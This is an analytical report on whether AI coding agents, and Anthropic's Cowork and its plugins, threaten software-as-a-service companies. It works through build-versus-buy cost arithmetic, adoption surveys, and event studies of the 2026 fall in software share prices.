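In July 2026, a team that had used AI to build its own replacement for Linear, a product for tracking software projects, went back to Linear. Maintaining its own tool was taking too much time away from the team's real work, according to a post quoted in *What you can't vibe code* (2026). The article predicts that many more teams will switch back in this way, because a subscription pays for somebody else to do the maintenance.

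Klotz cites estimates that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after it is first written. Suppose a tool would cost a company $300,000 to build and $700,000 to run over ten years. If agents cut the cost of building it by 90%, the company would save $270,000, or 27% of the total. Even if building it were free, the company would save only 30%.

Whether that is enough depends on the price of the alternative. A subscription for 100 people at $50 a month each costs $600,000 over ten years.

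| What agents change | Building | Running | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Building costs fall 90% | $30,000 | $700,000 | $730,000 |
| Running costs also fall by a quarter | $30,000 | $525,000 | $555,000 |
| Running costs also fall by half | $30,000 | $350,000 | $380,000 |

Even if its own tool is cheap to build, the company should keep subscribing unless running costs also fall by about 19%, which would make the tool cheaper than the subscription.

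Agents already do some maintenance, and can monitor a running program, find the cause of a fault and write a fix. Klotz expects running costs to fall moderately, with people still responsible for security, quality checks and deciding how the program should change. The company also has to pay for the AI. In EY's July survey of at least 500 senior decision-makers in the United States, most were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for use (EY, 2026). This cost matters most when an agent does the same task from scratch every day. Malo and colleagues point out that a program written by an agent need not use any AI when it runs.

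Klotz takes the 60% to 80% figure from books published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the programming, and mentions estimates as low as 40%. At 40%, the same 90% cut in building costs would lower the total by 54%, enough to make the program cheaper than the subscription without any saving on maintenance. But agents may write programs that are harder to maintain. Malo and colleagues cite research by He and others, which found an early gain in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity.

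Software companies have access to the same agents, and they divide their costs among thousands of customers. Klotz expects them to spend most of the savings on new features instead of cutting prices. But many could afford to charge less if customers threatened to leave. In the example, the software company could keep the customer by lowering its ten-year price from $600,000 to $350,000, but its shareholders would still lose more than 40% of the revenue from that customer.

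### Klotz's seven factors and four types

Cost and competitive advantage are two of the seven factors in Klotz's analysis, which draws on decades of research into what companies should make and what they should buy. Cheap programming lets a company build software around its own way of working, though the advantage won't last if every competitor can do the same. Agents also make it easier to meet unusual needs, provided somebody can describe them. That can be hard, because much of what a business does isn't written down and different departments may want contradictory things.

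Klotz's fourth factor is dependence on a supplier. A company that owns its code depends on an AI company instead of a software maker. Klotz considers this dependence milder, because several AI companies offer similar models and the company can move its code. Building is faster when an application is of a new kind, while buying is faster when existing products have years of accumulated features.

In regulated industries, quality and regulatory compliance strongly favour buying software. The last factor, the company's own skill, can outweigh the others. A company should not build important software if nobody there can direct agents and check their work, no matter how cheap building has become.

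Klotz then sorts business software into four types by how complex, company-specific and heavily regulated it is.

| Type of application | Examples | What Klotz recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Internal tools, simple reports | Build |
| Differentiating custom applications | Features for customers, automation of a company's own processes | Consider building first |
| Regulated standard applications | Health records, financial reporting | Buy |
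| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, supply chain systems | Buy, and build only extensions |

Klotz concludes that the threat is overstated for most types of business software. That is a slightly odd summary of an even split, since agents strongly favour building for two of the four types. For investors, how much companies spend on each type matters more than the number of types, but Klotz did not measure spending. Salesforce, SAP and Workday mainly sell products that resemble those in the bottom two rows, so the conclusion may hold for their shares even if companies build many small tools.

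The analysis is theoretical. Klotz thought it was too early to test it on real companies, because few had used agents this way long enough to know what maintenance would cost.

### When mistakes are expensive

Panigrahi's objection about tax filing concerns a cost that the table above leaves out. Malo and colleagues include it in a formula for the full cost of building a tool, which in words is:

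cost of building = writing + checking + moving the data + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failure

The expected cost of failure is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Building software makes sense if its total cost, including the expected cost of failure, is lower than the subscription plus the costs of connecting the bought product to other systems, administering it and being locked in to it. The comparison also includes things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust.

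Suppose a household pays $100 for tax software, and an agent it already has would prepare the return at no extra charge. If the agent is 5 percentage points more likely than the software to make an error that costs $3,000, the added risk costs $150 on average, so the software is cheaper. If the difference is only 1 percentage point, the added risk costs $30 on average, and the agent is cheaper. Panigrahi's objection therefore gets weaker as agents become more reliable, although many people would pay $100 to avoid worrying about errors.

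Better models do not change who is responsible for an error. Klotz points out that AI companies disclaim responsibility for the code their models write. If a company's in-house payroll program underpays its staff, the company bears the whole loss and may have broken the law. In finance and medicine, a company may also have to document that its software meets regulations, which established software makers have spent years learning to do.

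However, a contract with a software maker gives less protection than this comparison suggests. The sample playbook in Anthropic's legal plugin lists a liability cap of 12 months' fees as standard. Under that cap, a customer paying $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000 from a failure that cost it $1 million, so it would be paying mainly for the software maker's experience and certificates.

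### Which limits still hold?

Many claims about what agents cannot do come from tests of tools that programmers have since replaced. The Scholarly Kitchen's *A Platform Comes Apart* (2026) makes this point about several of the most-cited studies of AI programming. A randomised trial cited by Malo and colleagues found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, but it used tools from early 2025. Klotz cites a 2024 study in which more than 62% of programs written by language models had exploitable security flaws. Newer models may still write insecure code, but that study did not measure how often they do.

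Such evidence quickly goes out of date. Klotz reports that early agents in 2024 solved about 14% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source programs. By early 2026, the leading systems solved about 80% of a checked version of the test.

AI agents can now produce large programs. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the developers of an open-source project called the Craft suite began 12 applications intended to replace Photoshop, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and other well-known products. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public work. At least 61% of the recorded changes listed an AI model as co-author, most often Claude Opus 5.5.

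But the applications were far from finished. The project's own plans listed nine as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and rated the typical one 50% ready for real work. Journalists reported missing features and heavy memory use. The number of lines of code is also a poor measure of progress, since good programmers often improve a program by removing code.

Reliability has improved more slowly than the headline figures suggest. The April model that could complete 17-hour tasks half the time had an 80% success rate only on tasks of about three hours, and a company could not rely on a payroll system that worked on 80% of paydays. SaaSBench, another 2026 benchmark, found that agents still had difficulty setting up and connecting the many parts of a large company's systems. This supports Bhatia's point about software that companies have built into their daily work, though a better model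 could remove this limit within a year or two.

Bhatia's point about data is of another kind. No improvement in programming gives an agent records that it cannot reach.

### Legal research as a hard case

The January plugin and Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research database, do different jobs. Lawyers work almost entirely with text, which AI models handle well, and the fall in Thomson Reuters' shares after the plugin's release suggests that many investors therefore saw legal research as an easy business for AI companies to enter.

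The plugin's instructions deal with documents that the lawyer supplies, so Claude has all the information it needs to review a contract. A more capable model will therefore review it better with the same information.

Suppose a lawyer instead wants to know whether an employer can stop a departing engineer from joining a competitor. The answer depends on court rulings, perhaps some as recent as last week. The lawyer needs all the relevant ones and must know whether a later court has overturned any of them. A model that relies on its training may miss the new ruling or cite one that has been overturned, and better instructions will not fix that. Somebody has to keep collecting new judgments, organise them and record how they affect earlier ones, and Westlaw's customers pay it to do this.

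Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that case law and data gave Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis "a real moat" against competitors. The plugin's history supports his view, because LexisNexis added the open-source plugin to its own AI product on 24 February, less than four weeks after its release, while Anthropic could not copy the LexisNexis database.

Start-ups without their own database are more exposed. Kennedy thought that a contract-review tool with generic prompts, sold at £10 per user, had become harder to sell. Max Junestrand, who runs the legal AI company Legora, replied that a plugin was very different from a platform on which large legal teams work together. That was a fair description of the product in February, but Legora's advantage is in software, which agents keep making cheaper to write. Legora also builds on Anthropic's models.

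The publishers' advantage may not last either. Judgments are mostly public documents, and an agent could read each new one and note which earlier decisions it affects. Few law firms would want to do this themselves, because it requires so much checking, but a new publisher could do it once and sell the result to thousands of firms. Westlaw is therefore more likely to lose customers to a cheaper database than to a law firm's own tool.

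For now, lawyers are among the slower adopters of agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 5% of organisations had agents in wide use for risk, legal and compliance work, the joint lowest share for any kind of work listed.

### The lesson from print shops

New tools have let amateurs do professional work before. In *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, Kahn (2026) describes how desktop publishing let companies design and print documents in the office in the 1980s. It also made it easier to open a print shop. The number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, and employment in printing kept growing until 1998, even though people had predicted that desktop publishing would kill commercial printing.

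Typesetters and other specialists lost their jobs. The extra shops also competed for customers, profit margins shrank, and printers eventually had to merge to survive. Kahn thinks software could follow the same path, with AI leading to many more software companies and lower margins for all of them.

Kahn offers this as a reason to doubt that AI will kill SaaS, but it would reassure few shareholders, because an industry can grow while the average company in it loses value. An investor who sold shares in a large printing company in 1990, expecting desktop publishing to hurt its margins, would have been right about the margins even though the industry was about to reach its largest size.

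Kahn's other example is more encouraging for established companies. Cheap video cameras led to much more new material, and twice as many film titles came out in the 1990s as in the 1970s. Yet the major studios kept shooting on film, and the average cost of a feature film tripled between 1980 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation. Video was used for training courses and other productions whose makers would never have paid for a film crew. Similarly, most home-made software could be software that nobody would have bought.

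The British economist Ronald Coase argued from the 1930s onwards that whether a company buys what it needs or makes it depends on how easily it can write and enforce a contract. Companies buy standard goods because these are easy to specify, but tend to make things themselves when their needs are unusual or change quickly. On this view, companies would keep buying accounting software, but a firm with an unusual pricing method would build its own tool for it.

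Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who works on the same theory, told Kahn that AI could push companies towards either buying software or building it. AI lets software makers adapt their products to each customer cheaply, which favours buying. But some software makers also charge customers to move their data elsewhere, and a customer who resents that has a reason to build its own software. Lorenz Ekerdt, an economist at Stony Brook, expects an increase in niche software but thinks the existing firms will write it, because they already have the security rules and code reviews that other companies would have to set up.

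James Cortada, a historian of information technology at the University of Minnesota, expects any change to be slow. Companies have spent four decades moving away from COBOL and most of a decade moving to the cloud. He said using AI to write a payroll system was like changing a tyre on a moving car.

The COBOL example is weaker evidence than it looks, because by February Anthropic was promoting Claude Code for the slowest part of replacing COBOL programs. But companies are as afraid as ever of breaking their payroll, which would make them slow to switch even if the new program were free.

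### What customers have done so far

Malo and colleagues published their study in October 2026, so they could look at what people had built as well as what people might build. They asked four questions: whether agents can do more, whether people are making more software, whether more of it competes with paid products, and whether customers are switching. Even if the answer to one question is yes, the answer to the next may be no.

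People are making more software. On crates.io, a public library of components in the programming language Rust, the number of new packages grew by about 19% a year between ChatGPT's release and January 2025. After the first coding agents arrived in February 2025, the growth rate rose to 123%. Researchers also fitted a statistical model to four such libraries and found that growth sped up in all of them around that time, though the timing alone doesn't prove that agents were the cause.

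To test whether the new software competes with paid products, the researchers chose 12 commercial products before searching for substitutes, so that famous cases would not bias the sample. The list included Photoshop, Grammarly, Notion and the screen recorder Screen Studio. A broad search found 575 open-source projects that seemed to do the main job of one of the 12. Only 45 met a stricter rule that the project's description had to name the product it replaced.

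Even in the broad count, only 191 of the 575 projects, a third, began after February 2025, which does not show a sudden wave. People have long built free substitutes for commercial software, and most of these already existed while the companies they copied were growing. The newer projects may also be less durable. In a small comparison, they had a median of 4 contributors, against 167 for projects that began before ChatGPT, although the older projects have had years longer to attract contributors.

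The figures on purchases point the other way from those on building.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Projects calling themselves an "open source alternative", per 100,000 new projects on GitHub | 3.3 (2022) | 11.9 (latest 12 months) |
| Software that US companies write for themselves, share of software investment | 14.0% (2022) | 13.3% (2025) |
| Packaged software that US companies buy, share of software investment | 46.3% (2022) | 49.6% (2025) |
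| Yearly installations of Postman, a paid tool for programmers, through Homebrew | 63,350 (2019) | 139,258 (2026) |

A change could easily fail to show up in the investment figures. In-house software is valued at what companies pay the programmers who write it, so the figure would stay the same if agents let the same staff write twice as much. The figures also end in 2025, before Cowork existed. Data from Homebrew, a service for installing programs on Macs, cover installations, not payments. They show one free product gaining on a paid one, with installations of Bruno, a substitute for Postman, reaching 54% of Postman's. But Bruno began before ChatGPT, and Postman's installations kept rising.

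The best evidence that agents have changed what companies buy comes from the McKinsey survey, which collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves.

That is a high number so soon after coding agents became good, and it would worry anyone selling small products. But a company that skipped a $500 add-on counts the same as one that turned down a $5 million system. Nobody checked whether the home-made versions worked or were still in use. The team that went back to Linear, for example, could have answered yes while its own tool was running.

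In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 18.6% of the 13,338 programmers who build software inside their organisations said they were replacing paid suppliers. More than three-quarters wrote small scripts, and 63% made tools for their own teams. The two surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents, so the gap between 32% and 18.6% means little.

Malo and colleagues treat the evidence as a warning, because the ability to build software has grown much faster than any visible change in what companies buy. Extending METR's trend, they estimate that agents will complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, with an 80% success rate, sometime between September 2028 and August 2030. They say the strong form of the warning is wrong if few more builders are replacing paid suppliers by 2028 and the most exposed software companies show no pressure on seats or prices by 2031.

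### Personal tools and systems of record

Software shares had recovered much of their loss by late 2026. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, argues that investors reacted too early and to the wrong companies first, while others took the recovery as proof that the fear had been mistaken. Each person uses a word processor or slide program separately, even when an employer buys thousands of licences, so one person can change tools without disturbing anyone else. Systems such as Workday and Salesforce run processes that cross departments and sometimes whole supply chains. Selland calls these systems "safer for now, but not safe", and expects them to lose workflows one at a time.

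Selland says he is an enthusiastic Claude customer and already makes documents, slides and spreadsheets with it. Bhatia had made nearly the same distinction in January, when he granted that Cowork was good for personal productivity, but he used the distinction to argue that investors had little to fear. Personal productivity is a large business, however, and Selland counts Microsoft, Google, Adobe and Zoom among the companies in it.

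The findings of Malo and colleagues mostly fit this order of events. All six substitutes they found for Screen Studio appeared after coding agents arrived, and the Craft suite competes with Photoshop and Word, not Salesforce. But none of the 12 products in their sample was a company-wide system of record like Salesforce or Workday, so the findings cannot show that such systems are safe from replacement.

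Switching is also harder than Selland suggests, even for personal tools. An employee may make every presentation with Claude, but the employer holds the Microsoft licence and colleagues still send PowerPoint files. The employer can cancel that licence only at renewal, and will probably keep it until most of the department has stopped using PowerPoint.

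## Did Cowork cause the fall?

If Cowork caused the fall, software shares would have lost less had Anthropic never released it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so the claim rests on indirect evidence. The evidence supports the claim if the selling started soon after the news, software shares did worse than similar shares that the news did not affect, and no other news from the same days explains the fall equally well.

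The launch week meets these conditions fairly well. IGV began to fall the day after the launch, while the wider market barely moved. Most large software companies had not yet reported their results, so there was little other news about them.

The February plunge is harder to attribute because the worst of the selling came four days after the plugins were released, and other companies made news in between. Reinicke and colleagues reported that traders were blaming a release on Anthropic's website before the New York market opened on 3 February. Reuters' *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* (2026) was more cautious, attributing the view that Anthropic was the main culprit to "some investors". These accounts are some evidence of the cause, but people looking for a reason for falling prices can easily settle on the latest headline.

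### How to measure an abnormal return

Economists test claims like this with an event study, which compares a share's return around some news with the return it would normally have had. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × benchmark return)

The benchmark is an index or a group of comparable shares. Beta is how far the share usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%, and alpha is its usual return on a day when the benchmark doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, often about 100 trading days, and then add up the abnormal returns for the days around the event.

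If a software share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2, it should lose 1.2% on a day when the benchmark loses 1%. If it loses 5% instead, its abnormal return is −3.8%.

Nobody appears to have published an event study centred on 12 January or 3 February, but the reported prices are enough for a rough one. The table below uses an assumed alpha of zero and an assumed beta of 1.2 for IGV.

| Dates in 2026 | IGV's return | Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Abnormal return |
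|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 January | −6.4% | S&P 500 | −0.4% | −5.9% |
| 12 to 16 January | −6.4% | Nasdaq composite | −0.7% | −5.6% |
| 3 February | −4.6% | S&P 500 | −0.8% | −3.6% |
| 3 February | −4.6% | Nasdaq 100 | −1.6% | −2.7% |

The assumed beta has little effect on IGV's abnormal return against the S&P 500 in the launch week because the market barely moved. Even with a beta of 2, it would be −5.6%.

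Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If IGV's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, its five-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points (1 × √5). A loss of 5.9% is about 2.7 times that.

But an abnormal return does not show which news caused it. IGV fell 5.4% on 29 January, the day before Anthropic released the plugins, and that fall would also produce a large abnormal return.

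The measured effect of the plugins depends heavily on which days are counted. A window from the trading day before their release to the trading day after runs from Thursday 29 January to Monday 2 February, so it includes Microsoft's plunge but not Tuesday's fall in software shares. A window that continues for five trading days after the release includes Tuesday, but also Palantir's results, the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and weak US jobs data, which added to investors' worries that week, according to Neuberger Berman's *Software Leads AI-Driven Tech Rout*.

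A delay of a few days does not rule out a causal link. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares plunged a week later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares that episode with the reaction to Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026. Investors reacted to R1 only after the first usage figures and analyses came out, but to K3 almost at once. The study also lists other possible causes for each reaction. Both releases fell in an earnings season, and K3's also coincided with a wider repricing of chip shares and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran.

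### Disappointing results

In late January, software companies began reporting their results for the end of 2025. Reports from Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow gave investors reasons to doubt the industry's growth, according to Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’: Traders Dump Software Stocks As AI Fears Erupt*. By 3 February, 71% of the S&P 500 software companies that had reported had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% for the whole technology sector.

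That gap may reflect only a few companies' results, since it was early in the earnings season. Five successes out of seven give 71%, and a sixth would have raised the figure to the sector's. Every software company that had reported by then also beat its earnings forecast.

These results probably explain much of the fall on 29 January, but they came too late to explain the fall in the launch week. They are also a poor explanation for the fall in legal shares on 3 February, because Thomson Reuters shares plunged that day, two days before the company published its results.

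Weak results are not wholly separate from AI either. Microsoft's slower growth worried investors partly because the company was spending so much on AI. On Monday 2 February the investment bank Piper Sandler downgraded Adobe and two smaller software companies, Freshworks and Vertex. Its analyst Billy Fitzsimmons feared that "seat-compression and vibe coding narratives could set a ceiling on multiples". Vibe coding means having AI write a program from a plain description. An event study would treat the downgrade as a competing explanation for the fall, although Cowork had worsened the worry behind it.

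### Short sellers and automatic selling

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Tiger Brokers, citing the data company S3 Partners, reported that short sellers had made paper profits of about $24 billion on software shares in 2026 by early February.

This figure shows that the short sellers bet correctly, but not that they moved prices. Someone who shorted Salesforce in the autumn made money in February without selling any more shares. New short selling pushes prices down, but short sellers must eventually buy the shares back, which pushes prices up.

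Automatic trades may have mattered more. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites a JPMorgan analyst who described funds selling whole baskets of shares and using programs to reduce their positions. IGV also had its busiest trading day in 25 years. A fund that sells a basket sells shares in every company in it, including those the day's news does not affect. This could partly explain why a plugin for lawyers lowered the share price of a tax software company.

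Such selling can make a fall much larger, but something else usually has to start it. For example, some programs cut positions only after losses.

### Money moving to other shares

Investors had started to prefer chipmakers to software companies before Cowork came out. The Swiss bank Julius Baer described chips as the "picks and shovels" of the AI boom, while investors were coming to see much of the software industry as "optional". This preference fits January's trading well but the first week of February badly, because selling then spread from software to some chipmakers and other large technology companies.

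Companies other than chipmakers also benefited. Between late November and early March, investors moved money out of the largest American technology companies and into banks, energy, industrial companies and other cheaper shares, according to *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), a review by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Some of software's losses therefore came from a wider move away from expensive, fast-growing companies.

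The index company MSCI measured this move with a model that separates the returns of different kinds of company. Its *Markets in Focus* reports that three groups fell sharply in developed markets at the start of 2026: companies with fast growth, high profitability and improving analyst forecasts. In the United States the decline began in late 2025, and by February it was worse than during the dot-com crash or the pandemic. Many software companies were in all three groups. An event study that adjusts only for the overall market would count this whole decline as abnormal and might attribute it to Cowork.

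But adjusting for it can also remove too much. If fear of AI agents made investors sell software, and software makes up a large part of these groups, Cowork could have caused some of the decline that the adjustment removes.

### Interest rates

Joseph Sweeney, an adviser at the research firm IBRS, thought people were unfairly blaming AI. In IBRS's *SaaSpocalypse?* (2026), Sweeney pointed instead to a rise in the interest rate on US government bonds in late 2025. Higher rates reduce today's value of profits expected far in the future.

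A higher discount rate does lower a company's value. For a company growing 4% a year, raising the rate from 10% to 10.25% lowers the value by about 4%. But a fall of 30%, roughly what software shares lost between October and February, would need a rise of about 2.6 percentage points.

Long-term US government bond rates moved sideways from late November to early March, BIS found. In 2022, software shares fell by nearly 40% as the US central bank raised interest rates quickly, according to Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* (2026). In 2026 they fell almost as far without a comparable rise in rates. Investors may still have demanded a higher return from software companies in particular, but that would reflect their fears about the companies rather than the general level of interest rates.

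### A study of 31 companies

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), one of the few formal studies of Anthropic's effect on share prices, covers a different part of the episode. It examines 31 companies around three dates, mainly 24 February, the day after Anthropic promoted Claude Code for updating COBOL programs.

Gong divided the companies into three groups. Eight, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, sell services for old computer systems or help customers replace them. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and computing companies, whose average return Gong used as the benchmark.

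| Days included | Eight service companies | Sixteen financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 25 February | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| 23 to 25 February | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| Three trading days before 24 February to three after | −7.63% | −4.80% |

The service companies' mean abnormal return over three days was −6.39%, but without 23 February it was −0.92%. About 86% of the loss came on that Monday, when investors were reacting to both the COBOL announcement and the Citrini scenario.

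IBM's 13% fall accounts for only part of the group's average abnormal return of about −5.5% that day. It contributes about 1.6 percentage points to the average of eight companies, so the other seven must have fallen an average of about 4.4% more than the benchmark predicted.

Gong tested whether old technology was the reason by scoring each company on how often its official filings used terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe". If the COBOL announcement caused the losses, companies with higher scores should have fallen more, but they fell only slightly more, and the effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was −0.95, and researchers usually want a value beyond about 2 in either direction. Being one of the eight service companies was a better predictor, associated with an extra loss of 2.6 percentage points and a t-statistic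 of −1.95. This fits the Citrini scenario at least as well as the COBOL announcement, because a collapse in office work would hurt consultants whatever programming languages their clients use.

Gong also looked at 27 January, when Anthropic held an online seminar about using Claude Code in service companies. The eight companies' abnormal return was −2.22% over three days, but trading volume in their shares was normal. If the seminar had alarmed investors, more of them would probably have traded. Around 5 March, when Anthropic published research on AI and jobs, the service companies' abnormal return was almost zero.

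This study can't measure the fall in software shares because its benchmark includes Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and ServiceNow, which are among the companies whose losses need explaining. The other three members are Microsoft, Amazon and Snowflake. If all seven fell 10% in a day while IBM, with a beta of 1, fell 12%, IBM's abnormal return would be −2%. The benchmark's would be zero however far software had fallen. The method can show that IBM did worse than companies like Salesforce, but not how much worse Salesforce did because of Anthropic. Gong describes the results as exploratory, and the study is mainly about how AI agents could affect financial markets.

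### Shares around 29 model releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examined a much longer run of announcements. Like the study of job advertisements, it scores companies by how their shares moved with AI use in OpenRouter's records. This score, called AI beta, is calculated over the previous 13 weeks. It covers all AI use, not only use by agents, and measures that use by tokens, spending and users.

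The researchers collected 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek between April 2024 and March 2026. Before each release, they sorted American companies into five groups by AI beta. They measured each group's return from the release day to five trading days later, and subtracted the lowest-beta group's return from the highest-beta group's. They did the same for 36 releases by other AI companies.

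| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap after 29 leading releases (t-statistic) | Gap after 36 other releases (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Overall market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Market, company size and cheapness | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| Those three, profitability, investment and recent price trend | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

Shares in companies that tend to do well when AI use grows beat the others by 1.73% on average after a leading release. The fullest adjustment reduces the gap to 0.93%, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1% to 1.9%, which just includes zero. A positive effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The gap had also begun to widen before the releases, perhaps because news leaked or because these shares were already rising for some other reason.

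Claude Opus 4.6 is among the 29 releases, but Cowork and its plugins are not, since neither was a new model. The groups also do not separate software from other industries. High-technology companies had an average AI beta near zero, because chipmakers and others that gain from AI offset those that lose. AppLovin, which makes advertising software and is one of IGV's larger holdings, had the highest score in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD had one of the lowest.

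The study is still a useful guide to scale. If the usual gap after a major release is between 1% and 2%, IGV's shortfall of about 6% against the S&P 500 in the launch week was unusually large, even allowing for the different groups of shares being compared. Either Cowork alarmed investors far more than a typical new model does, or something else was also pushing software shares down. The researchers also found that the highest group beat the lowest by 0.60% a week across all weeks, and by 0.34% when they left out weeks with leading releases. Much of the gap between AI's likely winners and losers therefore arises in weeks without a leading release.

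The consultancy Prometeia measured how S&P 500 companies' returns differed from expectations after 13 important AI events between May 2025 and February 2026, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*. Software and IT companies did 0.75% worse than expected over the ten days after an event. For events between 2022 and 2025, they had done 0.37% better than expected.

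This change of sign suggests that investors had started to treat AI news as bad for software companies. But each of Prometeia's 13 windows covered 16 trading days, from five days before the event to ten days after. Together they total 208 trading days, about as many as there were in those ten months. The windows must therefore overlap or cover nearly the whole period, which makes it hard to distinguish a reaction to AI news from a steady decline.

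### Trigger, size and existing risk

Saying that Cowork caused the fall could mean that it set off the selling, that it explains how much the shares lost, or that it drew attention to a risk software companies already faced. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence that Cowork triggered the fall is good for the launch week and strongest for the legal shares on 3 February, which fell most after the release of a product aimed at lawyers. Other AI products could have had a similar effect, though. In the last week of January, Alphabet, Google's parent company, began to release Project Genie, which creates explorable worlds from a description or a picture, and shares in video-game companies fell. Investors were evidently ready to sell after any impressive demonstration. Without Cowork, software shares might have fallen a few weeks later after another release.

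Cowork is a much weaker explanation for the size of the fall. The Irish Times' *AI hype meets software reality in bloody week for stocks* (2026) reported that Salesforce had lost about 40% of its value before the February plunge. IGV's prices show roughly when the fall happened. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* reports that IGV fell 32% from its September peak to a low of $79.65 in early February, which implies a peak of about $117.

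| Period | IGV's loss, dollars | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| September peak to 9 January | 12.1 | 32% |
| Launch week | 6.7 | 18% |
| 17 to 28 January | 1.3 | 4% |
| 29 January, after Microsoft's results | 5.2 | 14% |
| 30 January to the early February low | 12.1 | 32% |

Nearly a third of the loss came before Anthropic launched Cowork. Even if Anthropic caused all the losses in the launch week and from 30 January onwards, it would account for only half the total. Its share was probably smaller, since the last row also includes losses from the jobs data and the automatic selling.

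Dividing the loss by date has a weakness, because one event can change the effect of another. Cowork may have unsettled investors enough to make them react more strongly to Microsoft's slower growth two weeks later, in which case some of the loss on 29 January should be attributed to Anthropic. Investors might also have ignored the plugins if Microsoft had reported a good quarter.

The third claim has the most support. Bain called Cowork the "spark" for the February fall, but said the industry was already slowing. Its main evidence is net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now, including extra purchases and cancellations, with what the same customers paid a year earlier. If customers who paid $100 last year pay $110 this year, the figure is 110%, and the company grows by 10% without any new customers. Bain found that this measure had stalled, that customers were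 moving money from software to AI projects, and that some software companies were reporting slower growth in seats.

Lenders' share prices also suggest that the worry was specific to software. BIS compared listed funds that lend to private companies and found that, between the start of October and early March, those with more of their money in software did about 5 percentage points worse than those with less. Interest rates and the economy cannot easily explain the difference, because they were the same or much the same for both groups.

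Share prices can show that investors took a risk seriously, but not that they judged it correctly. Some of the slowdown that Bain described also has nothing to do with AI, since many of the companies that wanted the core products had already bought them.

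## How did Anthropic and the software companies respond?

Anthropic did not accept that its products had caused the fall. Scott White, who runs its products for businesses, called it an overreach to connect the market's performance to any single release (Bousquette, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*). It would have been awkward for him to say otherwise, because Anthropic announced partnerships that day with several of the companies whose shares had fallen.

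### The event of 24 February

Anthropic announced the partnerships on Tuesday 24 February in a livestream called *The Briefing* (2026). McLaughlin, Holmes and Wingfield (2026) suggest in *Agent Toll Gates?* that news of the upcoming livestream may have helped set off Monday's selling. The COBOL announcement and the Citrini scenario are other possible causes.

Anthropic released ten more plugins, for fields such as investment banking, wealth management, engineering and human resources. This time it worked with companies that already sold products in some of those fields. Cowork could now connect to DocuSign, LegalZoom, FactSet and the index company MSCI, while Salesforce's messaging product Slack, the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) and S&P Global had built their own plugins, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's 'Cowork' Update Ignites Enterprise Software Stock Rally* (2026). Companies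 could also set up a private collection of plugins for their staff.

The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI models to other software. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to compare the profit margins of five retailers. The FactSet connector gives Claude a list of possible requests. Claude picks one, fills in the retailers' names and sends it to FactSet's computers, which check what the analyst is allowed to see and return the figures. Claude then puts them in a table.

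Investors liked the news. Salesforce rose 4% that day, FactSet 5% and DocuSign nearly 6%, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Anthropic Pushes AI Deeper Into White-Collar Work With 10 New Enterprise Plug-Ins* (2026). Part of the rise was a general rebound from Monday. Fintool's *Software Stocks Stage Relief Rally as Anthropic Pivots from Disruption to Partnership* (2026) puts IGV's gain at 2.4% and lists a 7.8% rise for Asana, a project-management software maker that was not among the new partners.

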